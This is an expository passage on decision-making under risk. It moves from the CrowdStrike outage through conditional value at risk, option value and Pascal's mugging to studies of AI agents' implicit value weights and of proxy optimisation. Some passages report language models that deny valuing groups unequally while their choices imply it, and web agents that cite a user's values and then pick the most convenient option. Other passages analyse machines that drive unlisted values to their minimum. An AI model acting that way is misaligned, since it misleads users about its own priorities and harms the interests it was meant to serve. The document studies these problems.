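In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike saved a little time on an update and caused an enormous loss. Its Falcon sensor is a program that runs on customers' computers and monitors them for attacks. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor first to its own machines, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company did not stage releases of its Rapid Response Content, the small configuration files it sends out to keep up with new threats.

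CrowdStrike released one of these files at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new file required the sensor to check a 21st input, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The sensor read past the end of the input list, which crashed Windows. The company's validation program missed the error because it was also designed for 21 inputs.

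Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) gives the best-known estimate of the damage, covering direct losses at the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Losses per company ranged from $6 million for a manufacturer to $143 million for an airline. Healthcare lost the most of any sector, at $1.94 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Parametrix expected insurance to cover no more than 10 to 20 per cent of the losses it estimated. CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk for insurers, put insured losses across the cyber insurance market at between $400 million and $1.5 billion, as CIO Dive reports. Parametrix published its figure five days after the outage and left out smaller firms, public bodies and companies in other countries, so the worldwide loss was probably larger.

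A staged release would have caused some delay. If one update in 10,000 contains a defect this serious, an unstaged update has an expected loss of $540,000. If sending each update to 1 per cent of machines an hour early would catch the defect, staging would avoid nearly all of that loss. Staging is then worthwhile unless an hour's delay costs customers more than about half a million dollars in total. A delay might cost that much when an update blocks a fast-spreading attack. The July file was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, so an hour's delay would probably have cost very little.

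CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases for these files. Each file goes to a test group and then to successively larger groups, with a pause at each step to check for crashes. Customers can choose when and where to install it.

### Probabilities from few events

The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, and CrowdStrike had no good way to estimate the real one. Its reasons for trusting the July file included the earlier successful releases of the same type, of which there were four. Four successes in independent trials would rule out only failure rates above 53 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. These releases were even less informative, because they accepted any value in the 21st field and so could not trigger the fault.

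The server program has the same difficulty. After *n* harmless cases in a row, the rate of harmful ones is, with 95 per cent confidence, below roughly 3/*n*. If the company has investigated 1,000 alerts of one kind and found no intruder, the rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, which is above both thresholds in the example. The company would need 15,000 harmless alerts in a row to show that the rate is below 0.02 per cent, and attackers may change their methods in the meantime. Expert estimates are not a reliable substitute, since people judge small probabilities poorly.

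### Ruin and conditional value at risk

Expected loss treats one loss of 5,000 as equal to 5,000 losses of 1. A company might survive the small losses but go bankrupt from the large one, and it would then have no later gains to offset the loss. A company that has a 0.1 per cent chance each day of a loss that closes it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 days. Expected utility can represent this by giving bankruptcy a much lower utility than the money lost would suggest. The weakness is therefore in measuring harm as a simple sum, though somebody still has to decide how much worse bankruptcy is.

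An average also doesn't show whether losses happen together. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers. In one case, each has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing today, independently of the others. In another, all of them receive the same update, which has a 0.1 per cent chance of crashing them all. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, but only the shared update carries a realistic risk of stopping the whole company.

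Conditional value at risk, or expected shortfall, distinguishes small certain costs from rare large losses with the same average. At the 95 per cent level, it is the average loss over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. For example, one policy might lose 10 units every day. Over 100 days, another might lose nothing on 95 days, 25 units on each of four days, and 900 on one. Both lose an average of 10 units a day, but over the worst five days the averages are 10 and 200, which are their conditional values at risk. Value at risk is the loss that a policy stays within 95 per cent of the time. It is zero for the second policy, so it does not reflect the 900-unit loss.

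For the 1,000 computers, the worst 5 per cent of days average about 3.5 failures if the computers fail independently and 20 if they share the update. For the worst 0.1 per cent of days, the averages are about six and 1,000. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply the same reasoning to groups of AI agents built on one underlying model. In their mathematical model, adding agents cannot reduce the expected shortfall below a certain floor, because all the agents share the same flaw. They include a bad software update as an example of a shared shock. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it shows how shared risks behave but does not measure their size.

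A program can minimise conditional value at risk instead of expected loss, or minimise expected loss while keeping conditional value at risk below a limit. Either way, it must calculate conditional value at risk over a long enough period. For a single alert with a small chance of being real, averaging over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes is the same as multiplying *L* by 20. With *L* at 500, this lowers the threshold from 0.2 to 0.01 per cent, so the program would isolate on every one of the thousand daily alerts and stop the order system. If the program calculated it over a whole day or year and included downtime in the total, that stoppage would count as a large loss.

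Choosing 95 or 99.9 per cent is a further value judgement about how much the worst cases should count. The measure also depends on the part of the distribution where the company has the least data.

### The value of deciding later

Some actions remove the chance to choose again. Suppose an engineer could wipe the server and rebuild it, at a cost of 100 units because recent orders would be lost. The probability of an intruder is 30 per cent, and an intruder who stays will cause a loss of 500. Doing nothing therefore has an expected loss of 150, so a comparison of these two options favours wiping. But she could also isolate the server for an hour, at a cost of 1, and inspect it. If the inspection is always right and she wipes the server only when it finds an intruder, the expected cost is 1 + 0.3 × 100, or 31. That is 69 units less than wiping immediately, and economists call this saving the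 option value of keeping the choice open.

*Metis AI* (Li, 2026) summarises two classic treatments of irreversible decisions. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its effects are uncertain, it is valuable to keep the ability to act differently as information arrives. In 1994, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option, since it uses up the right to decide later. An irreversible action should therefore have to meet a higher threshold than one based on its expected effects alone.

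Li concludes that programs which maximise expected value commit too early, which is true if they compare only wiping and doing nothing. If they also consider inspecting first, ordinary expected-loss arithmetic gives the figure of 31.

Waiting can also close off options. Leaving the server connected may be as final as wiping it, because nobody can recall a leaked record, whereas an engineer can reconnect an isolated server. An action can also be hard to undo even when it is easy to stop. CrowdStrike withdrew the file that caused its outage within 78 minutes, but ten days passed before it could report that about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were back online.

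Nagaraj and Lee prove that neither detection nor reversal can substitute for preventing an irreversible harm. Their proof assumes that no reviewer can intercept the action before it takes effect. Releasing an update in stages weakens that assumption, because most machines have not yet received the update when the first ones crash.

### Losses without a limit

For some risks, the expected loss may not be finite. Suppose a loss of 2 has a probability of one half, a loss of 4 a quarter, a loss of 8 an eighth, and so on without end. Each possible loss adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If the largest possible loss is about a million, the expected loss is roughly 20, and if it is about a billion, roughly 30. Distributions in which extreme losses become rare only slowly have fat tails. For these, an average of past losses can be badly misleading, because the record may not include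 any of the large losses that matter most.

The economist Martin Weitzman made a similar argument about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). People have only limited data for estimating how widely future outcomes vary. That uncertainty gives the distribution of outcomes a fat tail, even if it would have a thin one for someone who knew the true spread. He also assumed that the harm from losing a unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. His "dismal theorem" states that under these conditions society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount of present consumption to secure one more certain unit in the future. A finite answer requires a bound on how bad the worst outcome can be, and the answer then depends heavily on that bound.

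William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only if extreme outcomes are likely enough and harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition would oblige society to pay almost anything to remove a tiny risk of extinction, such as the risk from an asteroid strike, and people do not behave that way. He also argued that societies can learn and change course before the worst happens. His reply is convincing against the infinite result but less so on the practical problem, because a finite estimate can still depend mostly on an assumed worst case that no data can check.

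Extreme caution, which such results can seem to favour, needs a limit. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Li also cites, proposed a "heuristics of fear", which gives disproportionate weight to catastrophic outcomes when they are irreversible. If a program follows this idea without limit, anyone can make it take any action by describing a large enough loss, because the threshold *c* / *L* approaches zero as *L* grows. If someone claims that ignoring an alert has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a loss of a quadrillion units, the expected loss is 1,000, and the program isolates the server. Someone else can then claim that isolating it has the same chance of causing a loss ten times as large. No evidence supports either claim, but the program acts on the one with the larger loss. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

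Attackers could exploit the same weakness. If a program isolates servers at the slightest suspicion, an attacker can stop the company's business without breaking in, by sending odd traffic to every server so that the program disconnects them.

The company could cap the losses that its program considers, but then the outcome in hard cases would depend on the cap. It could ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but the result would depend on how it divides up the risk. If it ignores every alert with a 0.1 per cent chance of being real, and a thousand arrive each day, it ignores about one intrusion a day. A better rule is to count a loss only if someone can describe a mechanism that others can check. Under this rule, the company would have counted a crash like CrowdStrike's even before July 2024, because reading past the end of a list is a familiar programming fault. The rule would exclude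 the quadrillion-unit loss, but it could also exclude a real danger that nobody yet understands. British safety law instead requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

### Agents that use thresholds or pay for information

Recent AI agents have put these formulas to work. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built an assistant that offers help without being asked, for example to a programmer whose code has just failed a test. A language model estimates the probability that the user needs help and the probability that she would accept an offer. A missed opportunity costs something only if she needed the help, so the assistant makes an offer when the probability of acceptance is at least

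cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + probability of need × cost of a miss)

If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm and the user certainly needs help, the threshold is 25 per cent. If there is only a 20 per cent chance that she needs help, the threshold rises to 62.5 per cent. When the estimate is close to the threshold, the assistant runs a slower round of reasoning before it decides.

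In a test on 233 recorded sequences of user activity, 23 per cent of PRISM's offers were false alarms. The figure was 28 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, the larger model that supplied its training examples, and 52 per cent for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that had no such threshold. A panel of three language models, including DeepSeek-R1, judged the offers. Human experts rated 26 per cent of PRISM's offers as false alarms, against 30 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's, a slightly smaller gap.

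Fu and colleagues also tested the thresholds without the rest of the system, using uncalibrated estimates of need, whose probabilities did not match how often help was needed. A fixed threshold of 50 per cent caught 92 per cent of the cases where an offer was right, and 28 per cent of its offers were false alarms. A threshold calculated from the costs caught only 39 per cent, and 40 per cent of its offers were false alarms. So a cost-based threshold can do worse than an arbitrary one when the probabilities are wrong. If a classifier ranks cases correctly but gives distorted probabilities, Elkan suggests finding the best cut-off by testing on past cases.

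An agent can also gather more information before it acts, at some cost. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rely on facts stored in earlier sessions, such as a customer's address. An agent might reasonably use a sixty-day-old address to send routine documents but confirm it before sending something valuable. The paper's system, AMV-Guard, can go ahead, check first, or decline to act. If it doesn't check, it applies the *c* / *L* rule, comparing the cost of declining with the expected loss from going ahead. A check is worth its cost only if the result could change the decision.

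Their formula also applies to the server if isolating replaces declining. Suppose an alert has a 1 per cent chance of being real, isolation loses 1 unit, and a quick scan gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time. The probability of an intruder falls to about 0.11 per cent after a clean scan and rises to about 8.3 per cent after a scan that reports an intruder. Scanning is pointless if *L* is below 12, because the program should wait even if the scan reports an intruder, or above about 890, because it should isolate even after a clean scan. Between these values, the scan may be worth running. At *L* = 500, it is worth up to 0.39 units, or about 23 minutes of downtime. Higher stakes therefore justify more checking only up to a point, beyond which the program should isolate the server at once unless it can get a more reliable check.

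Wang and colleagues tested AMV-Guard on 640 simulated tasks, three times each, against a version that used the same information but did not adapt its checks as results came in. AMV-Guard spent 34 per cent less on checks. On tasks where the original request was sound, neither version let through a harmful action, whereas an agent that always went ahead acted harmfully in 67 per cent of them. But AMV-Guard was cautious, letting an action through in only 44 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent for the other version. When the researchers also counted errors in planning and in understanding the request, 7 per cent of all runs ended in harm.

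Wang and colleagues got weaker results in a second simulated environment, where they used only the core of the method. The core method spent 21 per cent less on checks than the non-adaptive version, but it completed 28 per cent of tasks instead of 30.5 per cent and still acted harmfully in about 8 per cent of cases.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the action and the evidence the same and changed only the size of the possible loss. AMV-Guard checked none of the low-loss cases, 16 per cent of the medium ones and 63 per cent of the high ones. It took no harmful actions in the high-loss cases, while a version that ignored the size of the loss took harmful actions in 64 per cent of them. The agent did not work out how bad each loss was. Wang and colleagues note that where the environment gives no measure of the consequences, somebody has to supply one by hand, and that a mistake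 in it changes, without warning, the point at which the agent declines to act.

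## The unstated value weights of language models

Suppose the company replaces its server program with an agent built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. The agent can read an alert and call the tool that isolates a server. Its instructions are to protect customer data and avoid unnecessary downtime, but they don't include an exchange rate between the two. The agent will still isolate the server at some alerts and leave it running at others, so its choices imply a rate, as the cut-off on the detector's score did. An engineer could look up the cut-off in a settings file, but the agent's rate isn't stored in any file, so researchers usually infer such rates by giving a model many choices and recording what it picks.

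### The price of an hour's wait

In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) measured how much money language models require before they accept an inconvenience on a user's behalf. They told six models to make decisions for a user. In one scenario, the user had just arrived at an appointment and was offered money to wait longer, and the model had to answer yes or no. Other scenarios offered money for walking to a different address, waiting for a late food delivery with nothing to eat at home, or receiving a painful electric shock.

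For a given inconvenience, such as a 60-minute wait, the researchers tried 100 rewards between €0.10 and €1,000, with five repeats. They then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* × *r*))

Here *r* is the size of the reward, and the fitting procedure picks *a* and *b* to match the model's answers. The curve reaches 50 per cent where *a* + *b* × *r* is zero, so the price is *r* = −*a* / *b*. This resembles the trade-off method used with people. The table gives the prices in euros.

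| Model | Wait 60 minutes | Walk 5 km | Wait 60 minutes for food | Shock at half the user's pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 2.57 | 2.15 | 1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 1.64 | 4.19 | 1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 4.03 | 5.93 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 22.25 | 23.18 | 148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 2.84 | under 0.10 | over 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 8.57 | 52.47 | 4.77 |

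The highest price for an hour's wait is 55 times the lowest. A firm that switched from one of these models to another could therefore change the weight given to its users' time without changing its instructions. No model is consistently more protective than the rest. Claude's price for the wait was twice GPT-4o's, but its price for the shock was about a thirtieth of GPT-4o's.

Some answers don't fit any fixed price. Llama's price for a 60-minute wait was €0.96, yet it would accept about €1 for a wait of up to five hours, so the last four hours added almost nothing to the price. Most of the models rejected or undervalued money offered for no wait at all, often explaining that the offer was suspicious. That is defensible, because a real assistant offered €1,000 for nothing should suspect fraud. Some models tended to refuse rewards of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting nearby amounts,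 which is harder to defend. The fitted price doesn't show these gaps, because it comes from a logistic curve in which acceptance rises steadily with the reward.

The prices also depended on wording. When the user made the request in the first person, GPT-4o's price for the hour fell from €5.32 to €2.49 and Claude's from €11.09 to €6.74. Llama's price barely moved under any rewording in English but rose above €1,000 in Chinese. Asking the models to reason before answering removed many of the odd refusals but cut Mixtral's price from €7.95 to €0.55. All six models are now old, and Cedro and colleagues did not collect prices from people, so we can't tell from their results which model comes closest to what users want.

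### From pairwise choices to exchange rates

A price in euros covers one trade-off at a time. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tried to recover a model's whole utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. They asked each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options half the time. The outcomes form about 125,000 possible pairs, so they used a sampling method that needs about 9,000 comparisons per model.

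They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes with equal average utility each get picked half the time. If the gap between the averages equals the combined spread under the square root, the model picks the better outcome 84 per cent of the time. A computer adjusts μ and σ until the formula's predictions match the recorded choices. To find an exchange rate, one looks for quantities of two goods with the same fitted utility. If saving 200 people in one country scores the same as saving 100 in another, the implied rate is two lives for one.

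Utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices predicted 92 per cent of the choices left out of the fit, against 50 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular, with *x* preferred to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. When asked directly, models denied ranking one group's lives above another's, but the exchange rates implied that they did. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models. Their comparison with random answers rules out pure noise, but it shows consistency only for one way of asking the questions.

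Critics of the exchange rates focused on how the questions were asked. When the options are "people saved in one country" and "people saved in another", it is unclear what happens to the people in the option not chosen. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one, taking into account what each suggests about the rest of the world. The rates may differ if the question specifies that one group will live and the other will die, because the model must then choose between lives. The answer format may matter too, since a model that must reply with a single letter can't reason about the choice first.

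In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested how much such exchange rates depend on the task the model is doing when it makes the choice. They used 50 outcomes and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models faced the same choices either as standalone questions or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and they could reason before answering. The broad ordering of outcome categories stayed the same, but the exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47.

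A change of that size would affect when the agent isolates the server. If the agent valued an hour of downtime at about 1,000 records instead of the head of security's 2,500, the threshold for an intruder who could reach 1.25 million records would fall from 0.2 to 0.08 per cent. The agent would then isolate the server at an alert with a 0.1 per cent chance of being real, instead of waiting.

More capable models can have less stable preferences. In a related test, Trhlik and colleagues asked the models to compare 15 countries on traits such as culture and democracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6's preferences differed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between contexts, while those of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, differed in 15. Asking the question on its own also gave atypical results, as every model then favoured wealthier countries more than it did on average over all five contexts.

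*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on trolley problems, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several. Rewording the prompt changed the results by 69 to 100 percentage points, and the paper concludes that no version of the prompt is neutral.

How the odds are described can also affect a model's advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared prompts that described the same odds as a chance of gain or a chance of loss. Changing the wording altered the models' advice more than repeating the same prompt did. Their risk scores shifted about five times as much when the chance of a good outcome was 20 per cent as when it was 80 per cent. The effect might therefore be small for an alert that is almost certainly harmless and larger for one that is probably real.

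### From answers to actions

A utility function that predicts a model's answers may not predict what it does. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, and also had them choose between gambles and sure amounts. A tenfold increase in the amount made GPT-5-nano's rating only about one and a half times as strong when it rated each outcome in a separate prompt, but more than nine times as strong when it rated all the outcomes in one prompt.

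The choices followed a different pattern from the separate ratings. Five of the nine models in the main test, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took at least 94 per cent of the gambles with the higher expected value and at most 10 per cent of those with the lower. In the two models Marks and Vollberg examined most closely, the ratings did not reliably explain choices better than the sums of money did. A company that asks its agent how bad a leak would be may therefore learn little about when the agent will isolate a server.

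*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether fitted utilities affect how well models work, using the same kind of utility function as Mazeika and colleagues. Models were told that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. Each prompt had two versions, one with an outcome the model had ranked high and one with an outcome it had ranked low. The paper reports a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behaviour, although the utilities had predicted at least 85 per cent of held-out choices.

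In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. They built copies of six kinds of site, including a shop and a flight-booking service, and gave four agents 14 tasks, such as buying milk or renting a car. Some instructions named one of the user's values, such as tradition or frugality, some named a concrete preference, such as vegan food, and the rest named neither. They analysed 427 completed runs.

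The agents often mentioned the user's value in their reasoning and then took the most convenient option. One agent, acting for a user who valued tradition, planned to look for family-owned or long-established cafés, but then filtered for ratings above four stars and selected the first result. When agents bought headphones for a frugal user, they consistently chose the first pair with a discount badge, even when comparable pairs without a badge cost less.

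When given a value to follow, GPT-4o took an average of 2.6 steps on tasks with discount or bestseller badges and 5.9 on tasks without them. Only six of the 14 tasks had badges, so differences between the tasks may explain part of this, but the effect remained after controlling for task type. Runs that followed the stated value also took more steps than runs that ignored it. A red "critical" label on a security dashboard might similarly lead an agent to act before comparing the alternatives.

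When the user stated no value or preference, the agents leaned towards cheap and popular products. Every carton of milk and pair of headphones they bought was among the cheapest 40 per cent on offer. When prices gave no clear guidance, they often chose highly rated products. This evidence comes from only 55 runs. Frugality may be a reasonable guess about someone who asks for milk and says nothing else, but it gives price a weight the user never chose.

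### Stating weights in the prompt

Instructions about values do change agents' behaviour. In the website study, agents given the same value followed more similar sequences of actions than agents given different values. Agents given concrete preferences acted on them more directly, for example by applying a price filter, but explored less and were less sensitive to competing considerations.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, measured such effects in money. They had language models choose between hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor and other features. They then estimated statistically how strongly the price and each feature affected the choice, and divided each feature's effect by the price's effect to get the amount the language model would pay for that feature. The amounts were generally higher than those from a study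 of human guests. They rose further when the prompt described a business traveller or included past choices of expensive rooms, and fell when it described a student on a budget or included past choices of cheap ones. The method did not work for several smaller models, which often picked whichever room came first or appeared to prefer higher prices.

A stated attitude to risk can also have a large effect. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had agents built on Llama 3.3 70B play a game in which larger rewards came with a higher chance of capture by a predator. Agents were captured on 14.5 per cent of trials when their prompts described them as risk-averse, 23.8 per cent with no description, and 58.1 per cent when described as risk-seeking, about four times the risk-averse rate. The experiment used only one model.

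These three studies stated weights in words or through examples. None of them gave an agent a figure such as 2,500 records per hour and checked whether its choices switched at that rate. A company therefore can't assume that writing such a figure into the prompt will make the agent follow it.

Training can also change a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, simulated by language models given profiles from United States census data. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on test questions. But on open-ended questions, it named the outcome with its highest fitted utility 30 per cent of the time, down from 36.6 per cent before training.

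An operator can trust the direction of a model's preferences more than a precise exchange rate between values. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit forums. All three tended to favour exploration and growth over benevolence and connection, and about 92.5 per cent of choices stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the options. But counting how often a model favours one value does not give an exchange rate, because the dilemmas differ in how much is at stake on each side.

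The company would have to test its own agent with the actual instructions, tools and alert format to find the exchange rate it uses. An engineer could vary the number of records at risk and the hours of downtime in simulated alerts, find where the agent switches from waiting to isolating, and compare that point with the head of security's answers. She would need to repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changed. The company could instead have the model estimate only the probability of an intruder and leave the weights and the threshold to ordinary code, much as the PRISM assistant does. The exchange rate would then be back in a settings file, and the company could check the model's probabilities against past alerts.

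## Why maximising a proxy can reduce the value it stands for

The weights in a settings file cover only the attributes that someone thought to list. Improving a listed attribute often uses time, money or attention that supports an unlisted one. A program that searches hard enough will find those resources and move them, so unlisted attributes can get worse even though nothing in the formula rewards changing them.

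### Omitted attributes under a resource limit

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe this with a simple model. A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and more of it is always better. More of it also always takes more resources, and only states that stay within a fixed resource limit are possible. A person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The machine then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the limit allows.

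Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum in that state. Lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources, and spending those on a listed attribute would raise the proxy. The state therefore did not have the highest possible proxy score, which contradicts the assumption that the machine had finished. The proof works for any method of optimisation. It also places no limit on how bad the exchange can be, so the machine will lower an omitted attribute by a large amount for a tiny gain in a listed one.

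Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a true value of 20. Suppose the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure, and no attribute can go below zero. Maximising the proxy then gives about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a true value of about 14.1. In their simulation, the true value rose, levelled off and then fell below its starting point for every pair of attributes they put in the proxy.

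Economists had already studied a similar problem in pay. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) considered an employee who divides her effort between several tasks when her employer can measure only some of them. Higher pay for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. For example, a teacher whose salary depends on test scores may spend less time on anything the test does not cover. A weak incentive can therefore be better than a strong one, and a fixed salary can be best if the employee would do some of the unmeasured work anyway, as many teachers would because they care about their pupils. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model includes no similar protection for the omitted attributes.

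### Happiness and beauty

Neth reduces the model to two attributes, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). Neither can go below zero, and the resource limit is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

so each further unit of either attribute costs twice as much as the one before. The true value is *x* + *y*, and the proxy is *x* alone.

The best possible state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a true value of 6.64. The proxy is highest when happiness is about 4.25 and beauty is zero, for a true value of about 4.25. The table shows one path a machine could take, starting with 3 of each.

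| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At the start some resources are unused, so the machine can raise happiness without reducing beauty, and the true value rises too. After that, it has to give up beauty to gain more happiness. The first unit of beauty given up adds 0.42 to happiness, and the last adds only 0.08. Someone who checked the results after the first step would conclude that the proxy was working well.

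The outcome also depends on where the machine starts. If it starts with 2 of each, the true value is 4, so the proxy's optimum of 4.25 is a small improvement. But the machine could have reached a true value of 6 on the way by raising happiness to 4 and then stopping.

### When is harm certain?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which maximising any incomplete proxy eventually does harm. It concerns the set of states that have at least a given level of true value and stay within the cost limit, ignoring the attributes' minimum levels. The condition holds if this set is compact for every level of true value, which means that the set includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction.

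If the condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the true value down to any chosen level or below, however low that level is. If the condition fails, this result does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy. The proof is similar to the earlier one. Compactness ensures that, among the states worth at least the chosen level, one has the highest proxy score. The machine can beat that score by lowering an omitted attribute further and using the freed resources to raise a listed one. The states with the highest proxy scores overall must therefore be worth less than the chosen level.

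If beauty in Neth's example could fall to −10 instead of stopping at zero, the proxy's optimum would have 4.32 units of happiness and a true value of −5.68. The ten-unit loss of beauty would add just 0.07 units of happiness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain that such results are likely when each attribute brings diminishing benefits or rising costs, because a trade that is worthwhile at first later becomes a bad one.

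Leaving an attribute out of a proxy is sometimes harmless. Neth gives a case in which the limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, the true value is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. Maximising either the proxy or the true value means putting everything into *y*.

One objection to compactness as an explanation of why proxies fail is that the theorem describes what would happen if an omitted attribute could fall far enough, and it may not be able to. In the happiness example, the theorem's condition holds, but a machine that starts with 2 of each attribute still ends up slightly better off because beauty cannot fall below zero.

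Neth also objects that the condition excludes any true value with a lower bound. If nothing can be worse than zero, then every feasible state is worth at least zero. The set of feasible states isn't compact, because attributes can fall without limit. Neth replaces *x* + *y* with 1 / (1 + e^−(*x* + *y*)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This formula ranks all states as before, and maximising happiness still leads to the same bad corner. But the condition no longer holds, so compactness can't be what makes the proxy fail.

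Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in any state with the highest possible true value, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy pushes all omitted attributes to their minimums, so it can't reach the best state when this condition holds. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. If so, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Starting with 3 units each of happiness and beauty meets this condition, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but starting with 2 units of each does not.

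Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it requires that losing the attribute be worse than the present. It is still useful, because people can often judge whether it holds without measuring anything. A hospital manager may not have measured her nurses' goodwill but still be sure that no saving would make up for losing all of it. Neth's conditions also assume less than compactness does. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, which can have gaps, and Minimal Balance requires only a view about which states are best.

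All these results concern the end of the process. They give no indication of how long a proxy will keep working.

### The dilemma for cost-benefit analysis

Neth argues that anyone who applies decision theory has to maximise a proxy, because the true utility function is usually too complicated to write down. If the conditions above hold, this will eventually fail. He concludes that procedures which maximise a function, including cost-benefit analysis, are often self-defeating in the long run.

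A decision theorist might reply that nobody has to write down a utility function, because someone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways already acts as if she were maximising one. Neth answers that consistency doesn't restrict what that function is, so an AI system could have perfectly consistent preferences and still kill everyone.

Measuring the true value may also be worth the cost. Neth defines the ideal proxy loss as the best possible true value minus the true value at the proxy's optimum. In the happiness example the loss is about 2.4, so finding a way to measure beauty is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

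His conclusion applies most strongly to systems that can reshape the world in many small steps. A program that only chooses between isolating a server and waiting can't drive anything to its minimum with one decision. But optimisation pressure can still build up, for example over thousands of alerts, or when engineers try thousands of settings and keep the one with the best score.

### Every attribute listed, but at the wrong rates

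Adding more attributes to a proxy does not remove the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute and rise with each of them, but trade them against each other at the wrong rates. In one example, a program runs a restaurant kitchen and counts both meals served and customer satisfaction. If it gives satisfaction too little weight, it spends the whole budget on as many cheap meals as possible.

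Their theorem covers states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the attributes have upper and lower limits, every such state is the best one according to some proxy of this kind, however low its true value. The restaurant is in such a state when it serves as many meals as it can to completely dissatisfied customers, because serving better food would mean serving fewer meals.

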